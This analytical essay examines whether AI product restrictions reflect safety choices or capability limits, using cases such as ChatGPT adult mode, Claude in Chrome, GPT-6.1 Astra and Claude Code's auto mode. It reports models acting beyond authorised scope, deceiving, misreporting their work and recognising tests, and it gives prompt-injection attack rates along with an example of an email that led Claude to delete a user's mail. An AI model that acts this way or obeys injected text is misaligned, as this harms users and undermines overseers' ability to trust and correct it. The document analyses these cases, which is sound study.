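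Altman had aimed to launch adult mode in December. That month Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told reporters to expect it in the first quarter of 2026. According to The Verge's *ChatGPT's 'adult mode' is expected to debut in Q1 2026*, OpenAI wanted to get its age-prediction model right first. The model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, reported that OpenAI was rolling it out by 20 January.

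The missing tool had arrived, at least in name, but in March OpenAI postponed adult mode again, this time without a new date. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* quotes a spokesperson saying the company wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", including gains in intelligence and personalisation, and that "getting the experience right will take more time".

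This is mostly a statement about priorities. eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Yet Again* nevertheless called it "safe to say" that the delay came from the complexity of the work and from OpenAI's safety and responsibility standards. In a record of the case, that explanation belongs under reasons supplied by others.

eWeek may have been partly right all the same. In testing, the age system took minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI's Adult Mode Hits Second Delay Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026). If a million under-18s used ChatGPT, about 120,000 of them would pass as adults. OpenAI could lower that number by treating every doubtful account as a child's, but then more adults would have to prove their age. It could also skip the guessing and ask everyone who wanted adult mode for an identity document, which is closer to what "verified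 adults" suggests. That would probably put off many customers. What OpenAI lacked was an age check that was both accurate and painless.

By 27 March OpenAI had shelved adult mode. The Daily Perspective (2026) reports that OpenAI worried about unhealthy emotional dependence and about minors gaining access, that investors saw the feature as a risky distraction, and that the company was turning towards business customers and programmers. Panzer's report mentions another reason for caution, seven lawsuits in 2025 over psychological harm. As of late March, OpenAI had not set a new launch date.

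Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, already had adult content when Simo spoke in December, so OpenAI could probably have launched something similar in 2025. It gave up some revenue by waiting for its age check. It is fair to call that delay a "safety choice", although it would be less fair if Grok's own age checks were good.

By March, the restriction probably had more than one sufficient cause. The age check's error rate might have stopped the launch by itself, and so might OpenAI's change of strategy. Even if OpenAI perfected the age check now, adult mode would probably remain unreleased until the company wanted the business again. Someone who had classified the case as an engineering delay in January would have expected a launch that spring.

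### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome (formerly Claude for Chrome), is the best documented of the four products because the company published how often its defences failed. The extension lets Claude click, type and fill in forms in the user's browser. The danger is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document and the AI follows them as if they came from the user.

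Anthropic began piloting Claude in Chrome in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to Max, its most expensive plan for individuals. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) describes tests with 123 attacks covering 29 scenarios. Without special defences, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one successful attack, an email citing "mailbox hygiene" told Claude to delete the user's messages, and it did so without asking the user.

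Anthropic then gave Claude better instructions for handling sensitive data, blocked risky kinds of website such as financial services, and began testing classifiers that look for suspicious instructions. The attacks' success rate fell to 11.2%. In a separate test of four attack types that only work in browsers, such as form fields that people can't see, it fell from 35.7% to zero.

These figures are for an autonomous mode in which Claude asks permission less often. Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic didn't recommend that mode, but still called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining that releasing such a product without completely reliable protection could be a good idea. By that standard, even the thousand-person pilot shipped without the safeguard.

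#### What Anthropic and its rivals had already shipped

Perplexity had already released Comet, a browser with a built-in AI agent. *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* reports that an attack on Comet could make it start password recovery for the user's Gmail account. A company could sell a browser agent with weak defences, but Anthropic chose to start with a waiting list.

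Anthropic already offered Computer Use, which lets Claude operate a computer by looking at the screen. Attacks on Computer Use succeeded more often than attacks on the new extension with its defences. Anthropic presented this as progress, but it also means that the company had shipped a comparable product with worse protection.

How much this counts against Anthropic depends on how similar the two products were. A developer could run Computer Use on a spare machine with nothing valuable on it, while the extension works through the user's existing logins. A success rate of 11.2% is much more alarming when the agent can reach someone's email. This is a fairly good reason to hold the extension to a higher standard, so the comparison with Computer Use weakens the case that Anthropic made a safety choice but doesn't refute it.

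#### How access widened

Before releasing the extension more widely, Anthropic wanted to get the attack success rates "much closer to zero". It opened the extension to all Max subscribers on 24 November 2025 and said that better defences had informed the decision. Anthropic had tested these defences against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

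| Model | No added safeguards | Safeguards from the August launch | Safeguards from November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Sonnet 4 is the same model in all three columns, so its fall from 10.7% to 2.0% came entirely from the safeguards. This is unusually clear evidence that a missing safeguard was a real obstacle, and that Anthropic had largely built it by the time it widened access. Opus 4.5 also resisted attacks better than the other models before Anthropic added any safeguards.

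Anthropic called a 1% attack success rate a "meaningful risk" and wrote that no browser agent is immune. An attacker who can reach a million users needs only a small fraction of attempts to succeed.

The timetable may have other explanations. Access went first to the Max plan and then, 24 days later, to the cheaper Pro plan and to business customers. A company short of computing power would have chosen much the same order. Anthropic had also added features during the pilot, including scheduled tasks and work across several tabs, so the product it had to sell in November was better as well as safer.

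The extension became generally available on every paid plan on 26 August 2026, a year after the pilot began. By default, a classifier now approves routine actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack from the company's original test succeeded against its newest models, even without the extra safeguards. Anthropic therefore retired that test and used stronger attacks from professional testers. None of these succeeded against Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with the current safeguards, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

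Anthropic also ran the new attacks against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards it had in November 2025, and 16.7% succeeded. When Anthropic opened the extension to all Max users, the success rate of earlier attacks against a very similar set-up was 1.4%. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic also changed the model's settings and how it graded the results, but most of the gap probably comes from the stronger attacks. The people who got access that winter were less well protected against a skilled attacker than the published 1.4% suggested.

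An attack success rate is a poor release condition unless the developer also specifies the attacker. A developer could honestly meet a 2% target by testing against last year's attacks. Anthropic reports a rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8 on its help page, but that figure comes from an internal test that combines known techniques.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of the distinction

The agents in the previous case could do their jobs, and Anthropic could improve the defences around them. OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra similarly. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, and it expanded its safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI then trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity, and planned to limit access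 to the most advanced cyber abilities. It released the model on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The model's hacking skill was separate enough from the protections against its misuse that OpenAI could add them without removing the skill.

GPT-6.1 Astra had a different fault. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and that it was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the launch, and the company confirmed it. Saachi Jain, its head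 of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised, and the other tested how it reported its own actions.

Suppose a shop asks such an agent to repair its checkout page before Monday. The agent can't get into the test server, so it uses an employee's saved password, repairs half the page and reports that everything works. Using the password is a security breach. The false report makes the agent unsafe, because nobody can supervise an agent without knowing what it did. The shop has also bought a bad product, since it can't take payments on Monday.

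The two earlier questions for finding the binding limit don't work well here. One is whether OpenAI would have withheld the model if it had worked. But most customers would say an agent works only if it does what they asked and truthfully reports what happened, so fixing the product would also fix much of the safety problem. Google's mislabelled photos raised the same difficulty. The missing part is a trait of the model itself, so there is no separate safeguard to add.

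#### What can still be separated

The improvement in GPT-6.1 was partly separate from the fault. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want persistence from an agent that works alone, but it also drives the agent to look for another way in when it is denied access. Some customers might have preferred GPT-6.1 to its predecessor, even with the overreach, because it finished more jobs.

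If an agent wastes its owner's afternoon, the owner can cancel the subscription, so the developer has a commercial reason to fix the fault. But if the agent gets into somebody else's account, the victim may never have chosen the product and so has no subscription to cancel. When a developer withholds an agent that its customers would happily buy, because of what it might do to other people, "poor quality" doesn't describe that choice. Nobody can say whether OpenAI made such a choice with GPT-6.1 unless the company shows how customers rated the model in trials.

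A sceptic could point out that OpenAI lost little by cancelling, since it had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and customers already had a new flagship model. The news also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over safety. But the Wall Street Journal broke the story before OpenAI confirmed it, which makes a planned publicity exercise somewhat less likely.

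#### The successor

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, fifty days after confirming the cancellation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the model for customers' hardest projects.

According to the summary reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". For example, an agent might not report that it couldn't reach the test server.

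Poor reporting was one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1, so OpenAI may have lowered its standard. Or it may have applied the same standard both times, if GPT-6.2's reporting was slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra's but far better than GPT-6.1's. Publishing all three models' scores on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 failed would settle this. OpenAI did at least disclose the weakness at launch.

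Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was not reassured by the comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which had already seemed "pretty misaligned" to him. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its scores are a less reliable guide to how it will behave in real use, and it can more easily meet a release standard based on those scores without being any safer.

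### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The filters are largely separate from the models, as Fable 5's classifiers were, so Anthropic can finish a model and still lack the safeguards to sell it safely.

The safety-choice view fits the announcement well, because Anthropic makes money by selling models and decided to stop releasing new ones to the public. But it is a poor description of how long the public will wait. The word "improve" sets no end point, since almost any new filter is an improvement on the last one. Anthropic could also sell a new model to selected customers without a "general release", as it did with Mythos Preview.

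Until Anthropic has a new model ready, it loses little by pausing. If it has one ready and keeps waiting while OpenAI or Google sells a comparable model with weaker filters, the pause will be good evidence of a safety choice. If Anthropic releases its model within weeks of a rival's launch and can't show that its filters have improved, the episode will look more like Google's release of Bard. Anthropic could make this easier to judge by publishing how often its present filters fail, the failure rate it is aiming for, and the attacks it will use to measure both.

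## How a classifier replaced human approval in coding agents

Anthropic made a classifier the default reviewer of actions in Claude Code, its coding agent, twelve days before the general release of Claude in Chrome. For more than a year before that, users had approved actions themselves.

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. At first it could read files freely, but before changing a file or running most commands, it showed a *permission prompt*, a short message that described the action and asked the user to allow or refuse it. Users could also choose to always allow a kind of command they trusted.

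Anthropic gave two reasons for this design. Its guide *Claude Code*, written soon after the launch, called the prompts a "deliberately conservative approach to prioritize safety". *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) listed "keeping humans in control" as a principle and used Claude Code's prompts as an example. The first reason is about preventing damage and the second is about who decides, but nobody had to choose between them while the prompts seemed to serve both.

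The prompts were on by default, but the early guide also described a setting, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, that turned them all off. It advised using this setting in a sealed environment without internet access. Claude Code could therefore already work without approval, so a capability limit can't explain the prompts. If Claude Code lacked anything, it was a safeguard that would make unattended work acceptable on an ordinary computer.

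### Why people stop reading permission prompts

A permission prompt protects users only if they read it, understand it and are willing to refuse. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses this example in a study of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't include enough information for the user to decide.

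Programmers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time. They clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect tiredness rather than trust.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting 97%. These figures are weaker evidence of carelessness than they look, because if 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will also approve 97% of prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

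Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting a task, so they were willing to refuse when they had something substantial to judge. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

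To ask for human approval less often without giving it up, Anthropic added a *sandbox*, which lets Claude write only inside the project's folder and blocks network access by default. InfoQ (2026) reports that this cut the number of approval prompts by 84%. But the sandbox takes work to set up, and it doesn't suit tasks that need the network.

### How auto mode works

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Actions pass through up to three stages:

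1. Claude Code allows tools that can only read, and anything the user has specifically permitted. It ignores permissions so broad that they would let any code run.
2. It allows edits inside the project's folder, because users can normally review and undo those with version control.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests. A quick first pass leans towards blocking. If that pass flags the action, a slower second pass reasons about it and makes the final decision.

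The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. Anthropic also removes the contents of files and web pages, which might contain a prompt injection. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

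One incident from Anthropic's log shows what the classifier is for. A user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code). Claude found copies on a shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The action was not malicious and was at least related to the request.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped like this. It also used 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work to count false alarms.

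| | Overeager actions missed | Ordinary actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First pass only | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both passes | 17% | 0.4% |

Anthropic chose to use both passes, accepting more than twice as many misses in return for far fewer interruptions. The miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permission prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action. It also said that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended using auto mode in isolated environments.

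#### From option to default

On 7 August Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans from 14 August. Users who had set their own default kept it.

Auto mode stayed optional for Enterprise customers and for people using Claude Code through the API or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic said this would give administrators time to review the change, and it planned to switch these customers within about a month. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 made auto mode the starting mode on every plan. In October Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

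In August, Anthropic judged auto mode by whether it was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". This is easier to meet than the standard of a careful reviewer, which Anthropic had discussed in March. It may still be the right standard for a default, since a default mostly affects average users. But neither of the March posts had made it a condition for release.

### Testing people against the classifier

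The main evidence for the switch came from an experiment for which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a purpose-built test environment rather than on their own projects. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered.

Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

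The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
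| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The table helps explain why Anthropic didn't keep the human as a second check. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, but with all the usual interruptions.

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like fatigue, but it may partly reflect who reached 50 prompts. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, and they may have been less careful from the start.

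#### What the experiment can't show

The testers had nothing to lose, and someone who approves a destructive command in a vendor's test environment might read more closely when their own code is at risk. However, the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful than usual. It's hard to say which effect was larger, but even triple their 13.6% rate would be far below the classifier's.

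The inserted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch. A clearly dangerous command in an unrelated task conflicts with what the user asked for, while Claude's real mistakes tend to look like reasonable attempts to finish the job. The classifier missed 11% of the inserted commands. It had missed 17% of the real cases in March, although Anthropic strengthened it between the two tests.

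Anthropic didn't report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in this experiment. A reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous command, so a catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March suggests that the classifier didn't outperform the testers by blocking indiscriminately, but it comes from a different test.

The biggest gap is that Anthropic compared the classifier only with the existing approval prompts. It didn't test whether people would do better if they saw five prompts a day instead of a hundred, or if the prompts explained the consequences in plain words.

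In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

This is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, but Yan's participants had a much easier job. The prompts were in plain language, the session took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions needed to be blocked. In real programming, dangerous commands are rare and people see prompts for hours. Still, Yan's result suggests that people have some ability to make this kind of decision, and that Anthropic's 13.6% is partly due to the prompts.

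#### Evidence from real use

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

This avoids the experiment's artificial setting, but users chose their own mode. People working on sensitive systems might prefer manual approval, and their mistakes would do more damage. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary use.

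Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of those attacks came from a set that Anthropic never had access to, so Anthropic hadn't simply patched the examples it was shown. Apollo built its attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% doesn't predict the miss rate in normal work.

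### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Six months before the switch, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.) Anthropic concluded that experienced users were still supervising, but had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong.

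This is plausible, but the increase in interruptions also has a simpler explanation. Someone who approves commands one at a time can refuse the next one, so they have less need to interrupt. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Most interruptions weren't about danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct Claude, and another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

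Interrupting is also a poor substitute for approval when an action can't be undone. A user who sees Claude rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, but can't take back an email Claude has already sent to a customer. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible, though these may be the ones that matter most.

Anthropic used these findings to argue that regulators shouldn't require human approval of every action, because such a rule would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The later experiment supports that argument. But Anthropic sells agents and would have to follow the rule, so it had a commercial interest in the conclusion.

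### Did Anthropic replace a tool or change its aim?

On one reading, human approval was a stand-in for a tool that nobody had built yet. Anthropic needed a way to stop an agent from deleting the wrong files, and in 2025 the only available check was the user. Anthropic was right to switch once it had a classifier that did the job better.

The sequence of events fits this reading well. Anthropic offered auto mode as an option for about five months before making it the default, and published its test results when it switched. It kept manual approval available and still recommends manual review when Claude changes important live systems.

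Anthropic also had commercial reasons to switch. Users at business customers that adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), and Anthropic pointed out that its newer models were more practical to leave running for hours. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, already had an automatic review mode. Anthropic would therefore have wanted auto mode to succeed whatever the tests showed, though that doesn't make the safety results wrong.

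On the other reading, Anthropic's aim in 2025 was for a person to decide, and by August 2026 its aim had become preventing harm. An agent can avoid all harm and still take decisions that its user wanted to make. Suppose a programmer asks Claude to speed up a website, and Claude replaces the database software that the whole project depends on. Every edit is inside the project's folder, so the classifier never reviews it. Nothing is lost and the site runs faster, but the programmer had reasons for choosing the old database and would have said so if asked.

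Programmers report milder versions of this. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than asked.

The two aims can also conflict in the other direction, with harm prevention taking priority over the user's decision. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

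Anthropic can reasonably reply that the classifier checks for the user's authorisation as well as for damage. Its instructions distinguish between an action the user authorised and one that merely relates to the user's goal, and they treat whatever Claude chose by itself as unauthorised. But in most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had correctly identified the danger and wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise Claude to overwrite the shared history of the code.

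Yan's study shows why consent is hard to delegate. In one version, a model reviewed the assistant's actions and sent the doubtful ones to the user for approval. It sent all 7 that went beyond the task, and users approved 46% of them. Some of those approvals look careless, such as letting the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. But 37 of 44 people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, presumably because they welcomed it. A filter that blocked every action beyond the task would have stopped that call.

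The first reading better explains why Anthropic dropped the prompts. Most users had stopped using them to make decisions, so the switch took away less control than the 2025 principle might suggest. The second reading is right about a gap in the evidence. Anthropic measured dangerous commands and harmful actions, but not how often auto mode makes harmless decisions that users would have wanted to make themselves. It could measure this by showing users a list of Claude's decisions from a session and asking which ones they would have liked to make.

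Anthropic's position on human control had also been changing. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from April 2026, kept human control as a principle but said that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. It recommended Plan Mode, in which the user reviews the whole plan before work begins. Users reject 39% of plans, so this probably preserves more real decision-making than the old permission prompts did. But users have to choose Plan Mode, whereas the prompts appeared automatically.

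People who value human decisions for their own sake, as some do in arguments about weapons, wouldn't accept a lower harm rate as a substitute. Anthropic never clearly said whether it held that view about coding. In its 2025 framework, it allowed users to grant lasting permission for routine tasks and expected the balance between autonomy and oversight to vary, so auto mode didn't break a promise. Anthropic hadn't committed to human approval before every change, though a customer might have read "keeping humans in control" that way.

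### Microsoft's copilot principle

Microsoft presented human control more firmly as a matter of design. After it announced Microsoft 365 Copilot in March 2023, its design team wrote in Microsoft Design's *Behind the design* that "Copilot isn't an autopilot" and that it required human oversight. The team gave a capability reason, that the system might produce wrong answers, and added that people and the system got the best results by working back and forth. It also called human agency essential to every design decision, and wrote that ethical considerations and human needs were "far more durable" than technology.

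That December, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, repeated the idea in an interview with NPR. In the text published by WFDD, a local station, he said "the one big design decision" was to think of the product "as a copilot, not as an autopilot". The human would be in control and treat the system's output as a first draft.

Ten months later, in October 2024, Microsoft published *New autonomous agents scale your team like never before*, which described agents that ranged from "simple prompt-and-response to fully autonomous". People would now interact with these agents through Copilot. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced "a new category of agents called Autopilots", which stay active in the background and act without a prompt each time. The first is Microsoft Scout, an assistant that can schedule meetings and prepare materials. Fortune (2026) reports that Nadella also announced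 a Copilot app with a function called Autopilot.

The name is a reversal, but Microsoft added a new kind of product rather than turning the 2023 one into an autopilot. The new kind was at first an experimental release for selected customers, and Microsoft still described Scout as working "under your control".

In 2023, control meant that a person edited each draft before using it. With Scout, it means that people and their organisations set permissions in advance, and sensitive actions "can require" a human to sign off, depending on how each organisation configures the product. Claude Code changed in a similar way when general rules and an automatic check replaced approval of each step.

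Microsoft's 2023 case for human review rested partly on models' mistakes, and that reason may well have weakened as models made fewer of them. If Microsoft had also meant, as a principle, that a person must review everything, that principle shouldn't have weakened. More likely it meant something looser, and the word "copilot" made a sensible precaution for an unreliable product sound permanent. Microsoft also gave less evidence when it announced Scout than Anthropic did for its switch. The announcement describes employees' experience with an early version but includes no test of whether permissions set in advance prevent as many mistakes as a person reading each draft.

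## Following the restriction after the capability arrives

In 2023 nobody outside Microsoft could have known whether its copilot principle would last, because an autopilot didn't yet work well enough to test it. Once a feature works, the developer has to decide again whether to withhold it, and that decision is evidence about the original one.

To follow a restriction, an outsider needs two dates. One is the day the capability arrived, which is usually an estimate. The other is the day the restriction changed, which often appears in a changelog or on a help page. The outcome then falls into one of four classes:

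- *Lifted with a named reason.* The developer ends the restriction and explains what changed, as OpenAI did when it credited a better safety system for letting DALL-E 2 users edit faces. Outsiders can check whether the thing it named had really changed. If it had, the original safety reason becomes more believable.
- *Lifted in silence.* The feature appears and the developer doesn't mention why it was missing, as when Claude got web search. This means little if the developer never gave a safety reason. If it did give one, its silence makes a practical limit more likely.
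- *Kept.* The feature works, the developer can afford to serve it, and customers still can't have it. This is the best evidence of a safety choice, as long as no law, contract or lack of demand explains it.
- *Made moot by a rewritten rule.* The developer changes a rule or definition so that the restriction no longer applies. It breaks no promise by releasing the feature, so the useful evidence is when and why it rewrote the rule.

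The wording of the original rule matters too. A developer that says "not until we have a consent check" is consistent if it launches on the day the check is ready. But if it says "we don't think software should copy people's voices" and launches as soon as the copies sound natural, the restriction was probably a capability limit.

A restriction that ends soon after the feature works was probably a capability limit, but this isn't certain, because companies also abandon principles they really held. Suppose a restriction is equally likely to be a principle or a capability limit, and that developers drop 70% of capability limits but only 10% of principles within six months of the feature working. (These numbers are made up.) If a restriction ends within six months, the chance that it was a capability limit rises from 50% to 88%. However, Google's caution about LaMDA seems to have been sincere,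 and it gave way within months of ChatGPT's launch. If such reversals are common enough that developers drop 50% of principles, the chance rises to only 58%.

### Deep research and persuasion

Deep research is an OpenAI feature that searches the web in many steps and writes a report with citations. ChatGPT subscribers had access to it in February 2025, but developers could not use the model through OpenAI's API until June.

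Persuasion risk would have been a sensible reason to delay the API. A ChatGPT user types one request at a time, while a program connected to the API can generate thousands of personalised arguments overnight. OpenAI was also studying the risk at the time, and wrote in its *Deep Research System Card* (25 February 2025) that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion in the real world, where people may see a message repeatedly or come to depend on its sender.

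However, the current card doesn't connect this work with the missing API access. Citing persuasion as OpenAI's stated reason would require a saved copy of an earlier version or another statement from the company.

OpenAI's own rules didn't require the delay. It could release any model that, with safeguards in place, it rated "medium" or lower on four risks, and it rated deep research medium on all four, including persuasion. The model had done well in one persuasion test, in which people compared its arguments with replies from a Reddit forum where users try to change each other's minds. OpenAI reported that its models, including deep research, had roughly an 80–90% chance of beating a randomly chosen human reply. In another test, deep research tricked GPT-4o into saying a secret word 24% of the time, compared with 62% for the smaller o3-mini.

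OpenAI also argued that deep research was a poor tool for mass persuasion because it was slow, used a lot of computing power and had low usage limits. This safety argument depends on limits on how the model is served, so it weakens as the model becomes cheaper and easier to access.

#### The rule changed before the API opened

Seven weeks after the date on the card, OpenAI replaced the rules with a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists the dangerous abilities the company tracks and the safeguards they require. The new version covered only "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

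OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would instead handle persuasion by relying on its rules for how models behave, restricting political campaigning with its tools, and investigating misuse such as influence operations.

Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected more strongly, pointing out that persuasion was also missing from OpenAI's second list, which was for risks that needed more research before it could track them properly. This is a good objection, because OpenAI had said in February that it didn't yet know how to assess persuasion well, which sounds like a reason for more research.

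OpenAI made deep research available through the API ten weeks after the new framework. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) dates the release to 24 June 2025, although the model versions are dated 26 June. OpenAI's developer announcement, *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3*, covers features and prices but doesn't mention persuasion.

The case therefore belongs in two classes. OpenAI rewrote the rule on persuasion in April and lifted the API restriction without comment in June. It didn't need the new rule to open the API, because the old one already allowed the release of a model with a medium rating. The rewrite mattered more for later models, because a "high" persuasion rating after safeguards would have blocked a release under the old framework, and after April no persuasion rating could.

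If OpenAI meant to finish its study before opening the API, it didn't wait long enough. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California and EU rules, lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk but says the company is still in the early stages of working out how to assess it. It argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand, which is reasonable because an influence campaign depends on how people spread the messages. This position also makes persuasion tests unlikely to delay a release again.

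Unfinished engineering could explain the four months at least as well. A deep research request can run for so long that the connection fails. On the day it opened access, OpenAI introduced webhooks, which notify a customer's software when a task is done, and recommended them for deep research.

The price supports OpenAI's view that propagandists would choose something else. One developer who replied to the announcement reported using about a million input tokens and a million output tokens per question, which would cost $50 with the larger deep research model and $10 with the smaller one. Even $10 is expensive for a single piece of propaganda, although a campaign could pay for one good argument and have a cheap model rewrite it thousands of times.

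### Voice Engine

For Voice Engine, unlike for deep research, OpenAI gave a public safety reason and partly said what would have to change before it lifted the restriction. The model copies a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI previewed it in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (29 March 2024), which said the company was holding back a wide release because of "the potential for synthetic voice misuse" and that the risks were especially pressing in an election year.

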